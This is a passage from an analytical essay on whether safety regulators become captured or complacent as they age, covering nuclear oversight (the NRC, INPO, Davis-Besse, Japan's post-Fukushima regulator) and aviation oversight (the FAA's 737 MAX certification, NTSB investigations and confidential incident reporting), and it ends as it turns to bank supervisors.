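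In the 1990s the bigger problem was inexperience. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) reported that 39 resident inspectors, 22 per cent of the total, left the programme in the 1997 financial year, twice the rate of three years earlier. Junior residents had been at their plants for an average of 1.4 years, so the five-year limit on postings affected few of them. The NRC nevertheless decided to phase in a seven-year limit from 1998, mainly to save a projected $1.75 million in moving costs, and that limit still stands. The NRC also discourages residents from socialising with plant employees, and its manual requires them to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site.

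Rotating inspectors guards against favours between people who have known each other for years, but it also leaves the inspectors knowing less about the plant. Judging by its own figures, the NRC had more reason to worry about inexperience than favouritism by 1997.

### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities reacted to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sends teams of engineers, some borrowed from other utilities, to each plant for about two weeks roughly every two years. It grades the plants and keeps the results confidential, but the chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

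The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's self-regulatory body, has no legal powers, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after its inspectors learned that control-room staff slept on duty. INPO's president then told the utility's board that the company's senior managers were to blame, and the top executives soon left. Utilities accept this treatment because they expect an accident at any one plant to bring new rules, and perhaps closure, to all of them. An industry in which one firm's accident helps its competitors would have less reason to police itself.

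American reactors became more reliable as the NRC and INPO aged. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. This improvement doesn't fit a simple account of regulatory decline, but it is weak evidence that the two bodies stayed vigilant, because owners also profit when reactors run without interruption.

### Davis-Besse, 2001 and 2002

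In 2001 the NRC nearly shut down the Davis-Besse reactor but decided against it. The agency later learned that the reactor was in far worse condition than anyone there had suspected.

The reactor vessel has a steel lid about six inches thick, and the control rods pass through it inside metal tubes called nozzles. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four American reactors. At two of them, some cracks ran around the nozzle. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside could blow the nozzle out, and the cooling water would escape through the hole.

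In August 2001 the NRC wrote to the operators of all 69 reactors of this type. It suggested that the twelve at greatest risk inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of the twelve without an agreed date. NRC engineers thought its nozzles were probably cracked, because inspections had found cracks at all six other reactors from the same manufacturer. On 16 November the director of reactor regulation sent his superior a draft order to shut the plant. In his covering memo he wrote that nobody could assure public safety without the inspection. The agency's lawyers had no objection to the order.

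FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait for its planned refuelling stop on 30 March 2002. An extra shutdown would be expensive, and the company could not get replacement fuel before February. On 27 November an NRC manager called the company's president to ask what it could offer to avoid the order. The next day FirstEnergy proposed to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and keep an extra operator in the control room.

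About a dozen NRC staff met that day and voted twice. They first chose between accepting the offer and issuing the order, and three people wanted the order. They then voted on whether a serious accident was likely before 16 February, and everyone agreed that it was not. This second test was much easier for the company to pass than the legal one, which lets the NRC act when it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, even if it cannot show that an accident is likely. Nobody kept minutes, and the agency took a year to write down its reasons.

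When FirstEnergy inspected the reactor's lid, it found 24 cracks in five nozzles, about what the NRC had predicted. During repairs in March 2002, workers also found a hole the size of a pineapple. Leaking acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a bulging stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to thirteen months. Had it failed, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and if the backup systems had failed too, the core would probably have melted.

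The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, investigated the decision to wait. In *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), he concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that staff had informally begun requiring absolute proof of a safety problem before they would close a plant. One senior official told him that lawsuits were a heavy burden, so the agency tried to make sure it would win before acting. Bell considered that worry unfounded here, because FirstEnergy's president had already told the director that he would shut the plant if the NRC called and asked.

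The commissioners rejected almost all of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), called four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and accepted only that staff should have documented their reasoning sooner. He pointed out that the August letter had allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the staff's prediction about the cracks was right. He thought it unfair to criticise a decision about cracked nozzles because of a hole nobody at the NRC knew about.

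Meserve is right about the hole, but he gave too much weight to the correct prediction. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) used outside nuclear engineers to check the risk estimate behind the decision to allow the delay. They found that the estimate understated the danger, yet was still above the level the NRC generally accepted. NRC staff had also told the commissioners' assistants that the delay did not explicitly meet four of the agency's five safety principles.

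The auditors' more serious criticism concerned the years before 2001, when the NRC had many signs of the corrosion. Unexplained leakage of cooling water rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998, and was still 0.15 to 0.25 after FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve. Between late 1998 and May 2001, plant workers cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. In 2000 a FirstEnergy official, by his own account, showed a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but said they would not have worried him at the time.

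The residents reported some of this, and little happened. The regional office considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it asked fewer questions and sent fewer inspectors. It was also short of staff and busy with worse plants. The inspector who oversaw the work on the lid in 2000 did not know about the NRC's warnings on acid corrosion. According to an NRC brochure, *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the agency had considered the danger as early as 1993 and agreed with the industry that somebody would notice a leaking nozzle before the acid did much damage. FirstEnergy employees had also given the NRC false information, which the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted in 2006, when it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

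### Whether age explains Davis-Besse

There is a fair case that the NRC became less bold about shutting down reactors as it aged. In 2001 it was 26 years old and had gone more than twenty years without a major accident, which is when James Reason would expect safety margins to shrink. It had also made reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" one of its goals. In March 1979, two weeks before Three Mile Island, the younger agency had ordered five reactors to shut because engineers had used a faulty method to calculate whether the pipes would survive an earthquake, although nobody had shown that the pipes would fail. GAO counted only one enforcement order closing an operating plant in the NRC's first 28 years, the one at Peach Bottom, but it seems to have left out the 1979 orders.

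But the agency was not always vigilant when it was young. In the months before it issued those orders, it ignored Creswell's warnings about the same plant. Politics also changed. In 1998, senators who controlled the NRC's budget threatened to cut hundreds of its staff unless it eased its demands on the industry. Two years later, it introduced an inspection system that kept minor findings out of its reports, including the leakage at Davis-Besse. Vacant posts and poor training were also major reasons it missed the corrosion. An agency of any age could have made the same mistakes under those conditions.

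The Davis-Besse case looks more like the soft capture that Agrell and Gautier describe, in which a regulator relies on the firm's information because gathering its own is expensive. Nothing in the case suggests that inspectors were protecting FirstEnergy in return for favours. Resident inspectors are supposed to prevent this reliance on the firm's information, but those at Davis-Besse saw the evidence and did not know what it meant.

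### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was ten years old on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulating and promoting it during their careers.

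In 2012 an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident man-made. It concluded that the power companies had captured their regulators, largely because they knew more than the regulators did. In 1993 a government safety panel considering whether plants had to be able to survive a long loss of power asked the companies to draft the explanation of why they did not have to. From 2006 NISA knew that a tsunami higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all electricity there, but it did not order the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to act. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, against a design height of 5.7 metres, but it did not tell NISA until four days before the disaster.

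NISA's failures started almost at once, so its age does not explain them well. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors told the ministry that the company had falsified safety records. Officials took two years to make the matter public, and they gave TEPCO his name. A defender of the life-cycle theory could answer that NISA was in effect much older than ten, since it inherited staff and habits from a ministry that had overseen reactors for decades. The NRC likewise inherited staff and habits from the AEC. Anyone testing the theory has to decide whether to measure an agency's age from its founding law or from when its staff began regulating under a predecessor.

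Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. By law its staff should not return to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The authority wrote tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and applied them to existing plants as well as new ones. Every reactor needed its approval to restart.

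By early 2026 the authority had approved eighteen reactors, fifteen of which had restarted, but it had also ruled against plant owners. In November 2024 it refused to approve Tsuruga 2 because the owner could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, over broken intruder alarms and an employee who had used a colleague's pass, and it kept the ban for more than two and a half years. In January 2026 it suspended its review of the Hamaoka plant after the owner disclosed that staff might have selected earthquake data improperly. The authority had started asking questions after a tip-off, the kind of warning that NISA had mishandled.

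Japan's nuclear regulator also shows signs of government pressure. After Fukushima, Japan limited reactors to forty years of operation, with one possible extension of twenty. In 2023 the government wanted to exclude the time that reactors had spent shut down, so that some could run past sixty. The Nuclear Regulation Authority approved matching rules by four votes to one. The dissenter, geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that the change did nothing for safety and that the authority was hurrying to fit the government's timetable.

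Critics on the other side complain that the authority is slow. Its review of one reactor, Tomari 3, took twelve years. Local governors and courts have also kept approved reactors shut, so the number of restarts is a poor measure of how strict the authority is. Its refusals are better evidence, and it made them while the government wanted more nuclear power. But the authority is only fourteen years old and was founded after a catastrophe, so even Bernstein would expect it to be vigilant now.

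### The NRC since 2024

In the United States, Congress and then the president decided that the NRC was too slow. The ADVANCE Act passed the Senate 88 to 2, and President Biden signed it in July 2024. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that the agency would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also cut the fees for developers of advanced reactors and set a 25-month deadline for decisions on certain reactors at existing sites.

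President Trump went much further in an executive order of 23 May 2025. He told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits, reorganise, and finish a wholesale revision of its rules by November 2026. Three weeks later he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029, without giving a cause. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court ruled on this kind of protection in 2026. Several hundred of the agency's roughly 2,800 staff left within about a year.

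The NRC has been rewriting its rules extensively. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), and then new rules on environmental reviews and radiation. On 22 October it finished the first major reactor rule under the order. Applicants may now support a licence application with results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has tested, although they must still meet the NRC's safety requirements. A week later it finished a rule on contested hearings, in which opponents challenge a licence. Hearings will start while staff are still reviewing the application, and most should end in about a year. In November it announced a direct final rule that narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, mostly to new kinds of reactor and significant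 safety questions.

Critics who call the old NRC obstructive have good evidence. Trump said in his order that utilities completed 133 reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978, but that only two authorised since then have entered service. The NRC bills applicants for its staff's time, so a long review raises a developer's fees as well as delaying its project. NuScale, whose small reactor was the first of its kind to win approval, says it spent about $500 million preparing its application. Critics also dislike the rule that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The rule has no fixed stopping point, so a plant that already meets the legal limits can keep spending money to prevent ever smaller doses.

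But slow licensing is not the main reason the United States has so few new reactors. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen large ones, and utilities completed only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and billions of dollars over budget. The others were not completed because of high costs, cheap gas and weak demand for electricity. The agency was also able to move faster even before the rewritten rules took effect. In March 2026 it gave TerraPower a permit to build an advanced reactor in Wyoming, two years after the application.

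The other worry is that the NRC is losing its independence. A president who can fire a commissioner without cause can influence the ones who remain. Since February 2025, independent commissions have also had to send their major rules to the White House for review. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the May 2025 order tells the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. If that is accurate, the agency has regained part of the promotional duty that Congress took away in 1974. The October rule on test data raises a similar concern, because the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power.

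The number of changes is also a risk. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, senators counted 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents and asked whether anyone had studied their combined effect on safety. They were most concerned about the proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and let workers average their doses over several years. Moltzen (2026), in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations*, noted that the NRC was proposing to scale back drug and alcohol testing after 1,174 plant workers failed tests in 2025, the most in five years.

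In the NRC's defence, the hearing rule does not change the standards that applicants must meet, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the advisory committee's own chairman supports its narrower role. Some of the changes carry out a law that nearly every senator voted for, and faster hearings are not necessarily worse. But the combination of fewer experienced staff, less outside review, and commissioners who know what happened to Hanson looks dangerous.

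Both complaints can be true of the same agency. The NRC took years over new designs, yet at Davis-Besse it relaxed its own deadline to suit an existing operator. The ICC similarly raised railway rates quickly but was slow to act on shipping lines' complaints. Faster licensing would fix only the delays. The overhaul is also evidence against the idea that old agencies become too rigid to change, since the NRC was fifty when it began rewriting most of its rulebook within months of a presidential order.

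Accident records will not settle the argument for many years, because serious accidents are rare even under a weak regulator. Staff dissent would be an earlier sign, and the senators asked for every formal objection that NRC employees had filed against the new rules. But the three employees who first voted to shut Davis-Besse in 2001 never filed a formal objection.

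## What happened to aviation safety bodies as they aged?

Two federal bodies have overseen the safety of American aviation for about sixty years, which allows a comparison that isn't possible for nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Congress created in 1958, writes safety rules, certifies aircraft, inspects airlines and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took over accident investigation from the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1967, recommends changes but can't order anyone to make them. Official inquiries have repeatedly found the FAA too close to Boeing and the airlines, while the NTSB still blames the FAA in public. This difference suggests that age alone doesn't make safety bodies passive.

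The FAA and the NTSB do different jobs, though. The FAA has to decide whether an aircraft is safe before anything has gone wrong, while the manufacturer loses money on every delay. The NTSB makes its judgement after an accident, when it has wreckage to examine and it is easier to look vigilant.

### The double mandate

The 1958 law made the FAA responsible for both the safety and the development of aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people, and critics accused the agency of letting the airline cut costs at the expense of safety. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, then asked Congress to reconsider the FAA's two duties (Lunken, *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*). Senator Olympia Snowe promised that a new law would end the agency's "dual and dueling missions" once and for all (Congressional Record,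 1996).

The law made only small changes to the FAA's role in promoting aviation. Congress replaced "promoting, encouraging" with "encouraging" in one passage, and gave another section the heading "Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". House and Senate negotiators wrote that safety was now the highest priority, but that they did not intend any change in the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address "any public perceptions" of a conflict between promoting aviation and keeping it safe. The government split the Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service, which had similar conflicts, but the FAA kept the same staff, managers and relations with industry.

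In 2003 the FAA announced a Customer Service Initiative, which defined its customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates and other services. The definition did not include passengers. So the FAA kept its promotional habit for at least seven years after Congress removed the word "promoting" from its mandate.

### Missed inspections at Southwest Airlines

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large piece of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to check older 737s regularly for cracks. On 15 March 2007 Southwest told the FAA inspector who supervised its maintenance that it had missed these checks on 46 aircraft.

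FAA rules required Southwest to ground the planes, but the inspector encouraged the airline to report the lapse through a voluntary disclosure programme, which spared it any penalty. The planes made another 1,451 flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When Southwest checked them, it found cracks in five. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) describes the case and followed complaints by two FAA inspectors. One of them, Bobby Boutris, described the case to a House committee in testimony that appears in PBS's *FAA Inspectors Claim Agency Was Lax on Safety Enforcement*.

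The case has traces of several mechanisms that capture theorists describe. Southwest's manager for regulatory compliance was a former FAA inspector who had worked under the supervising inspector. He moved between the two jobs in two weeks, then handled the airline's dealings with his old office. Complaints also had an effect, much as Leaver's theory of officials who avoid criticism would predict. After one of the whistleblowers raised his concerns, someone complained about him anonymously. The FAA never substantiated the complaint, but it took him off his oversight duties for five months. When another FAA inspector reported safety problems at Northwest Airlines, the airline complained and FAA managers moved the inspector to office work.

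Simple neglect also played a part. FAA inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with safety orders since 1999, and they had not completed 21 key inspections for at least five years. The inspector general had warned in 2005 that inspectors at several airlines were missing about a quarter of their planned inspections.

He recommended that the FAA rotate its supervising inspectors, as the NRC does with its residents. The FAA refused, calling the cost exorbitant. It estimated that moving the principal inspectors every three years would cost $12 million a year, less than a thousandth of its budget, while moving every flight inspector would cost $129 million. It did agree to bar former inspectors from representing an airline they had inspected until two years after they left the agency, and finished that rule in 2011.

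The same FAA office got into trouble again about a decade later, when several whistleblowers alleged that officials there had knowingly let Southwest operate unsafely. The FAA's own report covers these allegations, and AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that the agency found many of them to be true. The article also reports that the closeness between the agency and the airline extended to a friendship between Southwest's chief executive and a former acting head of the FAA, which a cooling-off rule for inspectors could not address.

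### How delegated certification works

The FAA cannot check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees make many of the safety findings. This arrangement, called delegated certification, is older than the FAA.

To get an aircraft design approved, a manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate, and the two agree which rules the design must meet. For a changed version of an existing model, the Changed Product Rule lets the company leave unaffected parts under older rules. The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, was the fourth generation of a design from 1967, and some of its parts had to meet only the 1967 rules.

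Next the company writes certification plans, each covering one part or system and explaining how the company will show that it meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to hand over. For the plans it hands over, company engineers do the tests and analysis, and other employees, called authorised representatives, check the results on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises the representatives and issues the final certificate.

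Much depends on whom the representatives answer to. The FAA used to choose them individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under the system Boeing joined in 2009, the company picked them and they reported to its managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work at the time of the MAX, and an FAA office of fewer than fifty people oversaw them.

Delegation helps because the people who designed a system usually understand it best. It is also an extreme form of the soft capture that Agrell and Gautier describe. In their account, the regulator relies on the firm's study to save money, whereas the FAA also relies on the firm's employees to decide whether the study is good enough.

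### The software on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and in a different position, which made the aircraft unstable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily.

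Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013, its officials decided to describe MCAS as a modification of an existing system so that the FAA would not ask for more training, and an authorised representative agreed. The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that the FAA had handed over 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing in late 2013, 79 of 91 three years later, and all of them by March 2017. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but gave that review back to Boeing late in the process.

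Meanwhile Boeing had changed the MCAS software so that it also worked at low speeds, where it needed to move the tail much further. FAA test pilots knew about the change. The FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment didn't, and he recommended delegating the system to Boeing. The FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual didn't know either.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a pilot would react to a false activation within four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing was not required to report this to the FAA and did not. In 2016 an authorised representative raised the two problems that later caused the crashes, repeated activation and bad sensor data. His colleagues dismissed his concerns or failed to investigate them properly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA.

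On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board, after its MCAS software had pushed the nose down more than twenty times. FAA certification engineers studied the software in detail only after the crash. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software due by 12 April 2019. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

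Delegation explains why FAA engineers knew so little before the first crash, but not why the FAA kept the aircraft in service afterwards. The agency made that decision itself, and it had the risk estimate.

### What the inquiries concluded

The official inquiries agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what kind of failure had occurred. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by American experts and regulators from nine other aviation authorities, found that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes or how pilots respond. An aircraft could therefore comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. The review took no position on whether delegation was a good idea.

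*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But it concluded that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not give its members enough independence, and that FAA engineers struggled to fit oversight in alongside their certification work.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further and called it regulatory capture. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request. It also cites an internal survey of the FAA's safety staff, in which 49 per cent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much.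 Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then controlled by Republicans, found that Boeing had improperly influenced tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

The evidence of capture is stronger for FAA engineers' managers than for the engineers themselves. Boeing took steps to keep the engineers from understanding MCAS, which would have been unnecessary if it had expected them to approve it anyway. The evidence about their managers comes partly from cases unrelated to MCAS.

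It is also hard to show that the FAA got worse with age. In June 1972, when it was fourteen, a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Ontario, and the crew barely managed to land. The NTSB asked the FAA to require changes to the door and the cabin floor. The head of the FAA instead made an informal agreement with the manufacturer, which promised to fix the door itself. In March 1974 a DC-10 without a proper fix lost the same door near Paris, and 346 people died, the same number of passengers and crew as in the two MAX crashes.

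Flying also became far safer under the FAA. By October 2019, only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Much of the credit goes to better engines, airlines and pilots, but the FAA certainly deserves some.

### Reform and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. The FAA must approve each new authorised representative, and it can't delegate findings on a critical system until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Managers who interfere with the representatives face fines.

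Two years later Congress relaxed one part of the law, which required a modern cockpit alert system on aircraft certified after December 2022. Boeing was going to miss that deadline with two more versions of the MAX, so Congress exempted them but required some other safety improvements in exchange.

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 above Oregon. Nobody died. The aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Workers had removed the panel for a repair and made no record of it. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. It also found that FAA inspections had repeatedly identified a problem with parts removal at Boeing, but the agency had failed to make the company correct it.

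This was a failure in manufacturing, which the 2020 law hardly touched. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and spent too much time auditing paperwork. The agency sent more inspectors to the factory and limited production of the MAX to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. In one, a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve an aircraft that did not meet standards, so that the company could deliver it on time. The representative refused, so the protection worked in that case, but such pressure had clearly continued after the reform.

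Two weeks later the FAA again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX and 787 aircraft, but only in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors issued them in the other weeks. In October the FAA raised the production limit to 42. In June 2026, the inspector general still listed two of his fourteen recommendations from 2021 as unfinished, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

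### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet approached Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people in the worst American airline accident in more than twenty years. The FAA runs air traffic control and draws the helicopter routes, so it was supposed to be overseeing its own work rather than a manufacturer's new aircraft.

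One helicopter route passed under the approach to a runway, with as little as 75 feet between a helicopter at its highest permitted altitude and a descending jet. NTSB investigators used data the FAA already had to count 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Regulators can learn from near misses, as the offshore drilling inquiry pointed out, but only if someone examines the records.

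The NTSB named the FAA first in its finding on the cause of the Washington midair collision. It cited the position of the route and the agency's failure to review routes and data regularly or to act on recommendations that could have reduced the risk. FLYING's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* also lists the air traffic controllers' workload and errors in the helicopters' altimeters, which the Army had not warned its pilots about.

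The accident fits James Reason's account of safety margins that shrink during quiet years, since the United States had gone almost sixteen years without a major airline crash. It fits a simpler explanation just as well, that no separate body checked the FAA's own operations before an accident. An agency that both regulates others and runs a service has a conflict of interest whatever its age.

### Why the NTSB has kept its reputation

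The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, alongside the FAA. Congress removed it by law in 1974, the year of the Paris crash, reasoning that no agency can properly investigate accidents and criticise other agencies unless it is "totally separate and independent" of them. Fifty years later, the board could blame the FAA for the Washington collision without the transportation secretary's permission.

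The board's only purpose is to find out why accidents happen and recommend ways to prevent them. It licenses nobody and has no duty to help an industry grow. A lenient finding is worth less to a company than a lenient rule, partly because the law bars lawyers from using the board's conclusions as evidence in suits for damages. In the bargaining model set out earlier, v is small, so a firm has less reason to seek the investigators' favor.

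The NTSB relies mostly on publicity where other agencies rely on legal powers. It publishes its evidence, holds public hearings and votes on the cause of major accidents in open meetings. Each accident renews public attention, so the loss of interest that Bernstein expected never lasts long. The board also investigates accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and ships, as its chairwoman explained to senators in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), so it has new work even in a decade with few aviation accidents.

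The transportation secretary must answer each of the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will carry it out in full, in part or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. The FAA is part of the department, so it can still refuse a recommendation, but only with written reasons. Charles Francis Adams's railway board in Massachusetts had similar influence in the 1870s, though he depended on the legislature's goodwill.

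The NTSB says that recipients have accepted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations since 1967. That is impressive for a body that cannot enforce them, but the figure counts a small change to a manual the same as an expensive change to every airliner, and it doesn't measure how long recipients took to act. From 2008 the board urged the FAA to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The FAA required most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their positions from 2020, but not to receive the signals from others, and the jet that crashed near Washington could not receive them.

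The FAA isn't always wrong to refuse an NTSB recommendation. Since 1990 the NTSB has wanted infants on aircraft to have their own restraints instead of sitting on a parent's lap. The FAA replied that some families, having to buy another seat, would drive instead, which is more dangerous. The NTSB rarely has to weigh that kind of tradeoff, so it can more easily sound uncompromising.

The board depends on industry too. It has only about 400 employees, so it invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to supply experts to its investigations, even when they may share the blame. It does enforce rules on these participants. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the door-plug inquiry after the company discussed unpublished details with reporters.

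In March 2025, before its final report on the Washington collision, the board made urgent recommendations about the helicopter route in NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic*. The FAA restricted helicopters there, and later removed the route, reduced arrivals at the airport and added controllers. The board eventually issued 33 recommendations to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. The FAA acted quickly on the most obvious danger while the whole country was watching, which is weak evidence of how it will treat the other recommendations.

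The board's independence from the president is now less certain. Its five members serve five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the law protects them from dismissal as it does the NRC's commissioners. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat whose term ran to the end of 2026, without publicly giving any of the causes the law requires. This did not silence the remaining members, who issued the finding against the FAA eight months later, but an investigation that embarrassed the White House itself would be a harder test of their independence.

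### Confidential reports from pilots and crews

The NTSB mostly learns from accidents, so aviation needs another way to learn from mistakes that end safely. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

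In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report such incidents, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 it asked NASA, which is not a regulator, to run the scheme. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may call the person who sent a report with questions. They then remove identifying details and publish the rest in a database. They also alert the FAA to urgent hazards.

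People who report within ten days also get some protection. If the FAA finds out about the mistake another way, it may still record a violation but will normally waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or people with another violation in the previous five years. The system has grown busier with age, and now receives around 100,000 reports a year and has taken in more than two million in total.

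Southwest's voluntary disclosure in 2007 also offered information in exchange for relief from a penalty. The official who accepted the airline's report was responsible for grounding its planes, and he wrongly treated the report as a substitute for doing so. NASA's analysts don't decide whether to ground planes. In 1996 Congress extended secrecy to safety information that companies give the FAA voluntarily, so outsiders can't easily check whether the agency is making that mistake again.

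Reports to the NASA system can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people choose not to report. NASA also can't make the FAA act on them. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Reagan National to the system for decades before the collision.

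## What happened to financial supervisors as they aged?

Bank supervisors, unlike the NTSB, do most of their work in secret. The oldest federal one in the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), dates from 1863. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is also the central bank, followed in 1913, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, in 1933. Each state also has a banking department. All these agencies were old when the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 surprised them, so banking seems a likely place to find the decline that Bernstein described. In most of the cases below, officials already had the information they needed, and the problem was what they did with it.

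### How supervision differs from enforcing rules

Bank supervisors check whether a bank has broken any rules, but they also judge whether its managers are running it safely, and they can object to a practice that no rule forbids. Examiners read loan files and question managers, then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating is called CAMELS, after its six parts: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay depositors who want their money) and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating raises the bank's insurance premiums and can block a merger.

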